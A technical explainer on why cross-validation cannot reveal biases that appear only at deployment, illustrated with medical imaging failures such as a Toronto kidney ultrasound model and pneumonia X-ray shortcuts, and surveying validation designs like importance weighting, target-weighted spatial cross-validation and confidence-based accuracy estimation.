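# Why cross-validation misses biases that appear only at deployment, and which validation designs detect them

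## What cross-validation measures

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will do on cases it has not seen, using only the data already collected. The analyst sets part of the data aside, builds the model on the rest, scores it on the part set aside, and repeats this until every case has been set aside. Cross-validation is a standard check in machine learning and medical statistics. It is limited because the cases set aside come from the same place, instruments and record-keepers as the training cases.

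*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which infants would need surgery. On a held-out random fifth of the original dataset, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new patients between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50. The first test used a single random split. Cross-validation would have used each part of the dataset as the test set in turn, but it would not have revealed the drop, because every test case would still have come from the original images.

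### Training, testing and folds

A predictive model is a rule that guesses the label of an input, such as "surgery" or "no surgery" for a scan, or "junk" or "not junk" for an email. Training data are past cases with both the input and the label, and training adjusts the rule until its guesses match those labels. Scoring the rule on the same cases overstates how well it will do on new ones, because a flexible rule can fit the accidents of its training cases and miss the pattern that would carry over. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes such scores as optimistic, sometimes wildly so.

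A held-out estimate is a model's score on cases kept out of training. With a single split, the estimate can depend heavily on which cases happen to be held out. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed an example with 120 cases, 20 of them positive, and held out 15%. That leaves 18 test cases and about three positives, so one more missed positive lowers the detection rate by about 33 percentage points. Over 20 random splits, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%.

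K-fold cross-validation spreads the testing over the whole dataset:

1. Shuffle the cases and deal them into k groups of equal size, called folds. Five or ten is usual.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a model on all the others.
3. Run that model on the first fold and record a loss for each case, meaning a number for how wrong the guess was. The simplest loss is 0 for right and 1 for wrong.
4. Do the same for every other fold, training from scratch each time.
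5. Average the losses over all the cases.

In symbols, for n cases with inputs x and labels y:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(y_i,\ \hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i)\right)$$

Here k(i) is the fold that contains case i, the f with the superscript is the model trained without that fold, and L is the loss. With 1,000 cases and ten folds, the developer fits ten models on 900 cases each and collects 1,000 losses, each from a model that was not trained on that case. The developer then usually trains an eleventh model on all 1,000 cases and deploys that model, which has not itself been tested.

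### Which error the average estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary least squares, the cross-validation score is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to other training sets of the same size, from the same population, than of the final model's error, so it is wrong to read the score as the final model's error rate. Ordinary least squares fits a linear formula by minimizing the sum of squared errors, and the proof assumes normally distributed noise of constant size.

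Once the inputs are fixed, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, the gaps between the labels and the fitted formula. The model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals. The score therefore gives no information about whether this particular fit has a lower or higher error than average. Bates and colleagues express the same result by comparing two datasets with the same inputs but independently drawn labels. The second dataset's cross-validation score is exactly as good a guide to the first model's error as the first dataset's own score.

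When cases vastly outnumber input variables, the final model's error is very close to the average error of models trained on other samples of the same size, so the distinction matters little. In simulations with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found that the cross-validation score tracked the final model's error only weakly. This result has not been proved for large neural networks, but it is a reason for caution. Cross-validation also slightly overestimates error, because each fold's model trains on fewer cases than the final one. In one simulation with 100 cases, the true error averaged 28.7% and the cross-validation estimate averaged 30.4%.

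The usual error bars are a bigger practical problem. Analysts commonly compute them as if the n losses were independent, but the losses are dependent because every case is used in both training and testing. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 input variables and built intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time. The intervals missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

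Nested cross-validation, proposed by Bates and colleagues, directly estimates the error in a cross-validation score. It sets one fold aside and runs ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimate. It then trains a model on all of those remaining folds, scores it on the fold set aside, and squares the difference between the estimate and that score. Some of the difference comes only from the small size of the set-aside fold, so the method subtracts an allowance for that. The average over many random splits shows how far a cross-validation score typically is from the true value, and this sets the width of the interval. In a further run of the same set-up, ordinary intervals missed the true value 28% of the time and nested ones 13%, but the nested intervals were about one and a half times as wide. The method also takes much more computing time, because with ten folds it fits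 100 models per random split, and Bates and colleagues used 200 splits. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) offers a fast resampling method that also handles performance measures the nested method may not.

None of this solves the kidney model's problem, which is that the infants who arrived in August 2020 effectively came from a different population than the training data. The error of the fitted model and the average error over other training sets both refer to new cases from the same population as the training data. Better error bars therefore give a more accurate range only for performance in that population.

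### Environments and shifts

Such populations differ in how their data are produced as well as in who is in them. Here, an environment is the measurement process, setting and labeller that together produce a model's inputs and labels. The labeller is the person or thing that supplies the label treated as correct, such as a radiologist, a lab test, a billing rule or another program. Mathematically, an environment is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input X and label Y.

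Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give an example where both the scanner and the patients change at deployment. Researchers collect brain scans of mostly older patients on a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner, and a team of radiologists outlines the tumours by hand. The hospital then runs the model on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and patients with a different mix of ages. Castro and colleagues add that any model built on such data learns to copy that team's way of drawing outlines, which may not match the tumour's true boundary. A model that copied the outlines well would still score well in cross-validation.

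A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) in training and in deployment. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y), it helps to identify which factor has changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of each label given an input stays the same. Suppose a kiosk owner uses spring records to predict from the day's temperature whether the ice cream will sell out. July has many more hot days, but a 25-degree day is as likely to end in a sell-out as it was in spring. Dockès and colleagues note that a flexible model can remain accurate under this kind of shift, whereas one that is too rigid may need its training cases reweighted towards those common in deployment.

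Label shift is a change in how frequent each label is, while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. In winter, a larger share of people with a cough have flu, though its symptoms are the same as in autumn. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule corrects the model's probabilities without retraining.

The correct label for a given input can also change. For example, an office may decide that supplier newsletters, which it used to accept, now count as junk mail, so identical messages need a different label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives new diagnostic criteria as a medical example and ranks this as the most severe form of shift. That seems right, because examining the inputs alone can't reveal it.

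Real cases rarely involve only one type of shift. In Toronto, obstructed kidneys made up about 11% of the original images and 26% of those in the live trial, and the live patients were younger. But the main cause of the lower live score was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the live images as JPEGs before the model read them, the score rose to about 0.85.

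A deployment-only bias is a systematic error that is present in the deployment environment and either absent from the training environment or counted there as correct. Random splitting cannot expose such a bias, and this can be proved in general. Dockès and colleagues point out that training and test cases picked at random from one sample share one distribution, so there is no shift between them to detect.

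### What the scores mean

The kidney model's 0.90 and 0.50 are values of the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC doesn't depend on how common positives are, so it is convenient for comparing datasets but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of positives the model flags, and specificity, the share of negatives it doesn't flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a case. In the live trial, the kidney model flagged every kidney at its chosen threshold, so its sensitivity for obstruction was 100%, its specificity was 0%, and its balanced accuracy was 50%.

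Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and it is usually what the person answering the alarms cares about. It depends heavily on how rare the condition is. Baygin and colleagues compared two constructed groups that had the same score distribution for positives and the same one for negatives. Both groups had an AUROC of 0.934, a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 82%. But 94.4% of alarms were correct in the group where half the cases were positive, compared with 47.2% in the group where 5% were.

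A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about a fifth of the cases to which it gives a 20% chance turn out positive. A model can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every probability it gives is double what it should be. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how this can happen. More than half of the city's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while its existing process flagged around 7% of the people on welfare. When Amsterdam tried the model on live applications, it flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for the real population.

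### Leakage, and what remains without it

Many models disappoint simply because someone did the cross-validation wrongly. One such error is leakage, in which information from the test cases passes into training. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 60 cases, 10,000 input variables of pure noise and random labels, so there is nothing to learn. If the analyst picks the variables that best match the labels across all 60 cases and only then makes the folds, the cross-validated accuracy is 93.3%. If the analyst instead picks the variables separately within each training portion, accuracy drops to 51.7%, about chance.

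Repeated records from the same person can also cause leakage. Six hundred segments of brain-wave recording from 30 people amount to fewer than 600 independent cases, and if one person's segments fall on both sides of a split, the model can score well by recognising the person. Repeatedly tuning a model against the same test set also inflates its score, though more gradually. To check for leakage, researchers can shuffle the labels and rerun the entire analysis, including every preparatory step. A score that stays clearly above chance indicates leakage.

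These faults are serious, but the analyst can find and fix them with the data in hand. Even a flawless procedure misses a bias that appears only at deployment. If the Toronto team had kept each child's images on one side of every split, chosen every setting inside the folds and computed the error bars correctly, the file format would still have been the same throughout the data.

Within one environment, properly done cross-validation catches overfitting, as the fall from 93.3% to 51.7% shows. It is also good for choosing between models, which Bates and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe as statistically easier in some sense than estimating the error itself. Competing models are tested on the same held-out cases, so an unusually hard batch tends to raise the error of all of them.

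The kidney project made this kind of comparison early on. *Automated machine learning-driven renal ultrasound interpretation accurately predicts future surgical intervention* (Erdman, Rickard and colleagues, 2019) used five folds for training and validation, then compared three versions of the model on a held-out set of 89 children. The version that used two views of each kidney reached an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.913 and 0.899 for the single-view versions. Those gaps are small for 89 children, but it was reasonable to choose the two-view model on that evidence. The team used the most recent cases as the test set, to stand in for future patients, but these cases still came from the hospital's existing collection.

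## Why training data alone cannot show a deployment-only bias

Random splitting misses a deployment-only bias because the training data look the same whether or not the bias exists. A made-up example with a single input shows this exactly and also shows how wrong any estimate must be.

### Two worlds with the same training data

A company wants to predict which returned parcels contain broken goods. Half of the parcels do. At the company's first warehouse, staff shake each parcel and put a red sticker on it if it rattles, and the sticker matches the contents 90% of the time. The model predicts "broken" for parcels with a sticker and "intact" for the rest, so its error there is 10%. The company then installs the model at a second warehouse.

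In world A, staff at the second warehouse also shake the parcels, and the error stays at 10%. In world B, a machine at the second warehouse puts a red sticker on every other parcel to divide them between two conveyor belts. The sticker now has nothing to do with the contents, and the error is 50%. Per 100 parcels, the counts are:

| | Sticker, broken | Sticker, intact | No sticker, broken | No sticker, intact | Model's error |
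|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Second warehouse, world A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Second warehouse, world B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

All the training data come from the first warehouse, so they are identical in both worlds. Anything the company computes from them is too, including the cross-validation score, its error bars, the calibration curve and the leakage checks.

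Let T be the error rate that some procedure reports for the second warehouse, using only the training data. Whatever number T is, its distance from 10% and its distance from 50% add up to at least 40 percentage points, because those two values are 40 points apart. T depends on which parcels happened to be in the sample and on any random choices, such as the split into folds, but it varies in the same way in both worlds. The average distances therefore obey the same rule:

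$$\mathbb{E}\,|T-0.10| + \mathbb{E}\,|T-0.50| \ \ge\ 0.40$$

Any procedure's average errors in the two worlds add up to at least 40 points, so it is wrong by at least 20 points on average in one of them. A procedure that always reports 30% achieves this minimum but is useless. Cross-validation reports about 10%, which is right in world A and 40 points off in world B.

More parcels from the first warehouse don't show the bias. With 1,000 parcels, the usual 95% interval around a score of 10% runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. With 100,000, it runs from about 9.8% to 10.2%. If the company is in world B, the extra data only make it more confident in the wrong number. Using more folds changes how the company divides the parcels, but they still all come from the first warehouse.

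In this example, looking at the unopened parcels in the second warehouse wouldn't help the company either, because half of them carry a sticker in both worlds. Knowing that half the returns are broken wouldn't help, because that is also true in both worlds. The worlds differ only in how the stickers relate to the contents, which the company can't see without opening parcels.

A manager who knows the business might sensibly put the chance of world B at 10%, and so expect an error of 14%. The 10% comes from knowing how warehouses work, and no analysis of the training data could supply it.

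### When accuracy can be identified

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the analyst knows the complete joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the complete distribution of inputs in deployment, which is far more than anyone knows in practice. A quantity is identifiable when only one value of it fits everything the analyst knows. Without further assumptions, accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if this knowledge determines P(Y | X) in deployment, the probability of each label given the input (Proposition 1).

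The proof has two cases. If only one P(Y | X) fits the data, the analyst can combine it with the known inputs to compute any model's error. The other case is that two versions, P and Q, both fit but disagree about some inputs. A model that predicts "no" wherever P gives "yes" a higher chance than Q does, and "yes" wherever P gives it a lower chance, makes more errors if P is true than if Q is true. Since both fit all the data, this model's error is not identifiable. Some models' errors are identifiable even in this case. For example, a model that tosses a coin, though useless in practice, has an error of 50% in both parcel worlds.

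It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs each follow a bell curve. In deployment the inputs follow the same two curves mixed in different proportions. This could be covariate shift or label shift. The data fit both, and the two assumptions generally imply different errors for the same model. (Garg and colleagues state that the errors differ for every model, which goes slightly too far. If the classes are equally common in training and the model cuts midway between the curves, the errors coincide.)

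Suppose the training data cover 1,000 people, half of them infected. A quick test is positive for 450 of the 500 infected people and 100 of the 500 uninfected people. A model that predicts infection whenever the test is positive is wrong about 150 people, or 15%. In deployment, 27% of people test positive, compared with 55% in the training data.

- Under covariate shift, the meaning of each result stays the same. As in training, 18.2% of positives and 11.1% of negatives are wrong, so the error is 0.27 × 18.2% + 0.73 × 11.1%, or about 13%.
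- Under label shift, the test still picks up 90% of infected people and wrongly flags 20% of the others. A positive rate of 27% then means that 10% of people are infected, and the error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 19%.

So the same data could mean that the model improved from 15% to 13% or that it worsened to 19%. Someone who tests positive has an 82% chance of being infected under covariate shift and a 33% chance under label shift.

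Knowledge of causes can help to choose between covariate shift and label shift. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, note that covariate shift corresponds to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects. An infection causes a positive test, so label shift is the more natural assumption here. This argument rests on biology, and the 27% figure does not support it. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

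### Reweighting the held-out cases

An analyst who is willing to assume covariate shift can correct the cross-validation score by importance weighting. Each held-out case gets a weight, equal to how common its input is in deployment divided by how common it is in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{Err}_{\text{deploy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\,w(X)\,L(Y, f(X))\,\right]$$

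The right-hand side needs labels only from training, because the assumption makes the terms for the labels cancel.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on younger patients and 25% on older ones. The training data are 80% younger and 20% older, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. At a hospital where 30% of patients are younger and 70% are older, the error rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 25% = 19%. Weighting held-out patients to match the hospital's age mix gives the same figure. Among 1,000 held-out patients, the 800 younger ones each get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the 200 older ones each get a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The model makes 40 errors on younger patients, which count as 15 after weighting, and 50 on older patients, which count as 175, for a total of 190 weighted errors out of 1,000.

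In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed using such weights in cross-validation. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), ordinary k-fold cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, and the weighted version becomes unbiased as the sample grows, provided the weights are correct.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the hospital example, the weighted estimate uses 1,000 patients but is only about as precise as an average over 390 equally weighted patients, because the 200 older patients receive most of the total weight. Kouw and Loog warn that a few cases can get very large weights when training and deployment differ greatly. They discuss this as a problem for training a model on weighted cases, but it also makes a weighted score unstable. If the training data contain no older patients, the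 formula divides by zero and there is nothing to reweight. Full correction is also not always best when training a model. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the best amount of correction as depending on unknown features, including the severity of the shift and the level of noise.

Importance weighting fails if the labels that go with a given input change at deployment. If a new scanner at the new hospital blurred older patients' images in a way the recorded age doesn't capture, and this raised the error on those patients to 40%, the true error would be 29.5% but the weighted estimate would still be 19%. In the parcel example, stickers are equally common everywhere, so every weight is 1 and the weighted score is the original 10%. Kouw and Loog point out that analysts cannot verify these assumptions in practice, since the underlying distributions are unknown.

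Under label shift, the method weights cases by class. The analyst has to estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs. In the infection example, 27% of people test positive, so the infected share is (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. If the test flagged infected and healthy people at nearly the same rate, the denominator would be close to zero and a small sampling error in the 27% would cause a large error in the estimate. Class weighting also fails if the infection changes, say to a variant that the test often misses.

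Even when covariate shift holds, an analyst with a finite sample may need more than that assumption to build a model that works. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists five impossibility results that include covariate shift among their assumptions. These results don't contradict the weighting formula, because they concern the related task of learning a good model for the new setting without labels from it.

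### Weighting validation to match a map

Maps suit this approach well because the analyst knows in advance every place where the model will make a prediction. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, study models that fill in a whole map from scattered measuring stations. Stations tend to cluster, so in ordinary cross-validation a held-out station usually has close neighbours in the training set, whereas much of the map has no stations nearby.

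Their target-weighted cross-validation works as follows:

1. Describe every point on the map by its environment, such as elevation or population density, and by its distance from the nearest station.
2. Hold out one station at a time and also drop all the stations within some radius of it, varying the radius, so that the tests include long-distance predictions.
3. Divide each descriptor into a few bands and work out what share of the map falls in each band.
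4. Weight the held-out cases until their shares match the map's, band by band. Survey statisticians use the same technique, called raking, to make a sample match a census.
5. Take the weighted average of the losses.

Raking matches each descriptor separately, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how common every combination of elevation, density and distance is. That makes the weights more stable than a direct estimate of the ratio in the formula above, but particular combinations may still be mismatched.

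Brenning and Suesse tested the method on simulated maps, where they knew the true value at all 10,000 grid points. They placed 200 stations at random, in clusters, or mostly towards one side of the map, and repeated each layout 100 times. Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic when the stations were clustered or mostly on one side. Holding out whole blocks of stations tended to be too pessimistic. Only the target-weighted and importance-weighted scores, both with the varying radius from step 2, were nearly unbiased for all three layouts and both types of model.

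They then mapped nitrogen dioxide, a traffic pollutant, across Germany from 503 stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so ordinary cross-validation gave too much weight to the hardest places to predict. The weighted estimates of error were typically 15–35% lower. Mismatched validation data can therefore make a model look worse than it is. Nobody has measured the pollutant across the whole country, however, so the only evidence for the lower estimates is the simulations and this explanation of why the ordinary estimates are too high. The weighting also reduced the effective sample from 503 stations to 63, which is few for a national map.

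Target weighting fails where parts of the map are unlike any station, and it needs a known target, which a forecaster in a changing environment may not have. It also shares the main weakness of importance weighting, which is that it cannot detect a change in how the descriptors relate to pollution. If cities banned diesel cars after the training year, the same population density would correspond to less pollution. But the map's descriptors would stay the same, and so would the weights and the estimated error.

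### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Another family of methods uses the model's own confidence. A classifier usually attaches a number between 0 and 1 to its answer, and lower numbers tend to go with more mistakes. Garg and colleagues turn this into an estimate of accuracy called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

1. Run the finished model on labelled held-out cases from training and count its errors. Say it gets 100 out of 1,000 wrong.
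2. Find the confidence threshold that exactly 100 of those cases fall below. Say it is 0.7.
3. Run the model on unlabelled cases from deployment and count how many fall below 0.7. If 230 out of 1,000 do, the estimated error is 23%.

The method sets the confidence threshold so that, in the held-out data, as many wrong answers fall above it as right answers fall below it. The estimate stays correct in deployment as long as these two groups remain the same size there.

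ATC works well on many image datasets. Garg and colleagues trained a model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on newly collected photographs and on sketches. ATC's estimates of accuracy were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for averaging the model's confidence. On satellite images from later years and various regions, ATC was off by 2.7 points. It did much worse on four datasets where familiar categories contained unfamiliar members, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. Its average errors on these datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

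ATC can detect some of the accuracy lost when a shortcut stops working. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model that relies on one dependable feature and one that just happened to correlate with the label in training. The model assigns lower confidence to cases where the two features conflict, so if these cases become more common, more fall below the threshold and the estimated accuracy correctly drops. But in the same set-up, narrowing the range of the dependable feature makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

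*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves ATC by giving each predicted class its own threshold. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single threshold fits badly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection of skin-lesion images and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. Plain ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 8.3 points on average. Class-specific thresholds reduced this error to 6.0 points, and a combination of several methods reduced it to 3.9. They chose different combinations for different tasks, so a new user may not get the same improvement.

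Accuracy is also the easiest figure to estimate this way. Across three classification tasks, the combined method's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy but 24.1 points for positive predictive value. An error that large makes the estimate nearly useless to a hospital deciding whether its staff can cope with the false alarms.

ATC cannot detect mistakes that the model makes confidently. In world B, the stickers look exactly as they did in training, so the model is just as confident as before and ATC returns the same estimate as in world A. Li and colleagues state that performance is not, in general, identifiable from unlabelled data. They designed their tool for changes of scanner, protocol or site that largely preserve the relation between input and output, and they advise against relying on it when the labelling rules or the population have changed.

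### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Before estimating accuracy, an analyst can check whether the deployment inputs differ from the training inputs. One way is to mix the two sets, train a second classifier to guess which set each case came from, and score it on held-out cases. An AUROC near 0.5 means this classifier could not tell the two sets apart. A high AUROC means the inputs have changed, and the cases it classifies most confidently often show how. Garg and colleagues describe detecting such changes as possible but difficult.

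These tests need no labels, so they can run from the first day. In Toronto, a detector that examined the pixels might well have picked up the new file format before anyone knew which infants needed surgery.

An alarm doesn't show that the model has got worse. With enough cases, the test will detect differences that have no effect on the predictions, such as a new date stamp in the corner of every image. Changes in the mix of cases can also be harmless. If a hospital starts to see more patients of a kind the model handles well, the inputs shift but accuracy improves.

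The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because some harmful shifts don't change the inputs. World B is one example, and the office that began to count supplier newsletters as junk mail is another. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which deployment labels are randomly wrong regardless of the input. A model's measured accuracy falls, but no test of the inputs could detect the shift.

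An input test is best used to decide when to collect labels. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labelling when their various confidence measures disagree strongly, or when the estimated mix of classes differs greatly from the mix in validation. This catches some problems early, but labels are still needed when the test detects nothing.

### Whether the worst case is contrived

One could fairly object that world B is contrived, since many models do work in new places. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) argue in *Beyond Discrepancy* that worst-case theory is often too pessimistic about such models. They assume that some representation of the inputs supports good predictions in both training and deployment, and ask what data an analyst needs to find it.

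To adapt their answer to the parcels, suppose the company knows that either the sticker or the parcel's weight reliably predicts breakage at both warehouses, but not which one does. If the sticker fails to predict breakage in the training data, the company can rule it out from those data alone. If both signs work in training but the second warehouse's stickers are a colour the first never used, the company can rule out the sticker by looking at the unopened parcels, under the assumptions Bhattacharjee and colleagues make. If both signs work in training and look normal at the second warehouse, but disagree about some of the parcels there, the company must open a few.

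This is a good reason not to be too pessimistic, and it explains how models can succeed in settings that look very different from their training data. But the company had to know beforehand that one of the signs was reliable in both places. Proposition 1 requires this kind of assumption, and the training data can't confirm it.

The evidence on how often such assumptions fail is mixed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a short list of possible labels, with thresholds set on training data so that the list should contain the right label 90% of the time. When a classifier was moved from clip art to photographs of the same objects, its lists contained the right label 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst category. When a classifier of human actions was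 moved to a dataset recorded with different sensors, its lists contained the right label 50% of the time overall and never for the worst action. Han and colleagues note that no statistic available from the training-data thresholds alone determines in advance how well the lists will perform after such a move.

The two-world argument shows that a good cross-validation score is equally compatible with success and failure when the environment changes, so the score gives no reason to expect one over the other. The argument doesn't imply that most models fail. A file format was enough to cause the Toronto failure, and the measured failures in later sections have similarly ordinary causes, such as different equipment or a different person supplying the labels.

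A few labels from deployment can reveal a deployment-only bias, which no amount of training data can do. Suppose the company opens 20 parcels at the second warehouse. It should find about 2 wrong predictions in world A and about 10 in world B. If it concludes that it is in world B whenever it finds six or more, it will be mistaken about 1% of the time in world A and 2% of the time in world B. Detecting a smaller difference takes more labels, and so does guaranteeing a result for every category. Han and colleagues' procedure needed at least 74 labelled examples of each of 60 kinds of human action to give a useful guarantee for all of them at once.

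## When the measurements or the setting change

In the parcel example, the sticker stopped predicting breakage once a machine began applying it. Medical images contain similar cues. A chest X-ray shows the patient's lungs, but also traces of the machine, the image processing and the technician's habits, any of which can correlate with a diagnosis in one place and not in another. Such a cue is called a shortcut when a model relies on it.

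### Why every fold rewards a shortcut

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines. Staff wheel the portable one to patients too ill to leave their beds, and everyone else goes to the fixed one. The archive holds 500 films from each. Pneumonia appears on 200 of the portable films and 25 of the fixed ones. A model that predicts pneumonia only from which machine took the film gets an AUROC of 0.75.

Ten-fold cross-validation confirms that score. Each fold has about 50 portable films, about 20 of them with pneumonia, and about 50 fixed films, two or three of them with pneumonia. A rule learned from nine folds therefore works on the tenth. At a second hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, the rule gives every film the same value, so its AUROC is 0.5.

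A model learns whatever features lower its training loss, and a bright letter in the corner of an X-ray is often easier to learn than a faint haze in a lung. Choosing between models by cross-validation makes the problem worse, because a model that uses both the lungs and signs of which machine took the image will outscore one that uses only the lungs.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image-recognition network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, kept each patient's X-rays on one side of the split, and used the Indiana X-rays only for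 testing.

The network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out films from both hospitals, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of NIH films, so a random positive film probably came from Mount Sinai and a random negative one from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861 without examining the lungs at all.

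A network can easily make that distinction. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when they divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

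They then tested directly whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC, held-out films from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
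| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the held-out score predicted the Indiana score well. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. A developer who chose the network with the highest held-out score would have picked the one of the five that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.55 to 0.73. But the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced datasets.

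The risk exists even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable film came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that the hospital's system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

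Networks trained at a single hospital did only slightly worse in Indiana. The NIH network fell from 0.750 to 0.725 and the Mount Sinai network from 0.802 to 0.756, and neither drop was statistically significant. Zech and colleagues could not separate every cause of the differences between hospitals. For example, most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The five constructed datasets are the most convincing part of the study because the researchers set the pneumonia rates in them.

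### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained detectors on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays of healthy or otherwise ill people from another. Any difference between the sources then separates the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They took positive X-rays from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH collection of 112,120.

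The networks did very well on held-out films from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. These networks also did well on their own held-out films and poorly on the other dataset. In every case, all of a patient's films stayed in one fold, so the high scores did not come from recognising patients.

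Simpler networks had the same gap, so an overly flexible model did not cause it. The Spanish positives had come from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal, but this did not explain the gap either. The gap remained after DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film to find out what the networks were using. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker had, and only four raised the negative film's score as much. This is strong evidence that the markers mattered for these two films, but two films aren't enough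 to determine how much the markers contributed to the overall score.

A common remedy is to train a network so that its internal representation of an image contains no information about the image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the diagnosis.

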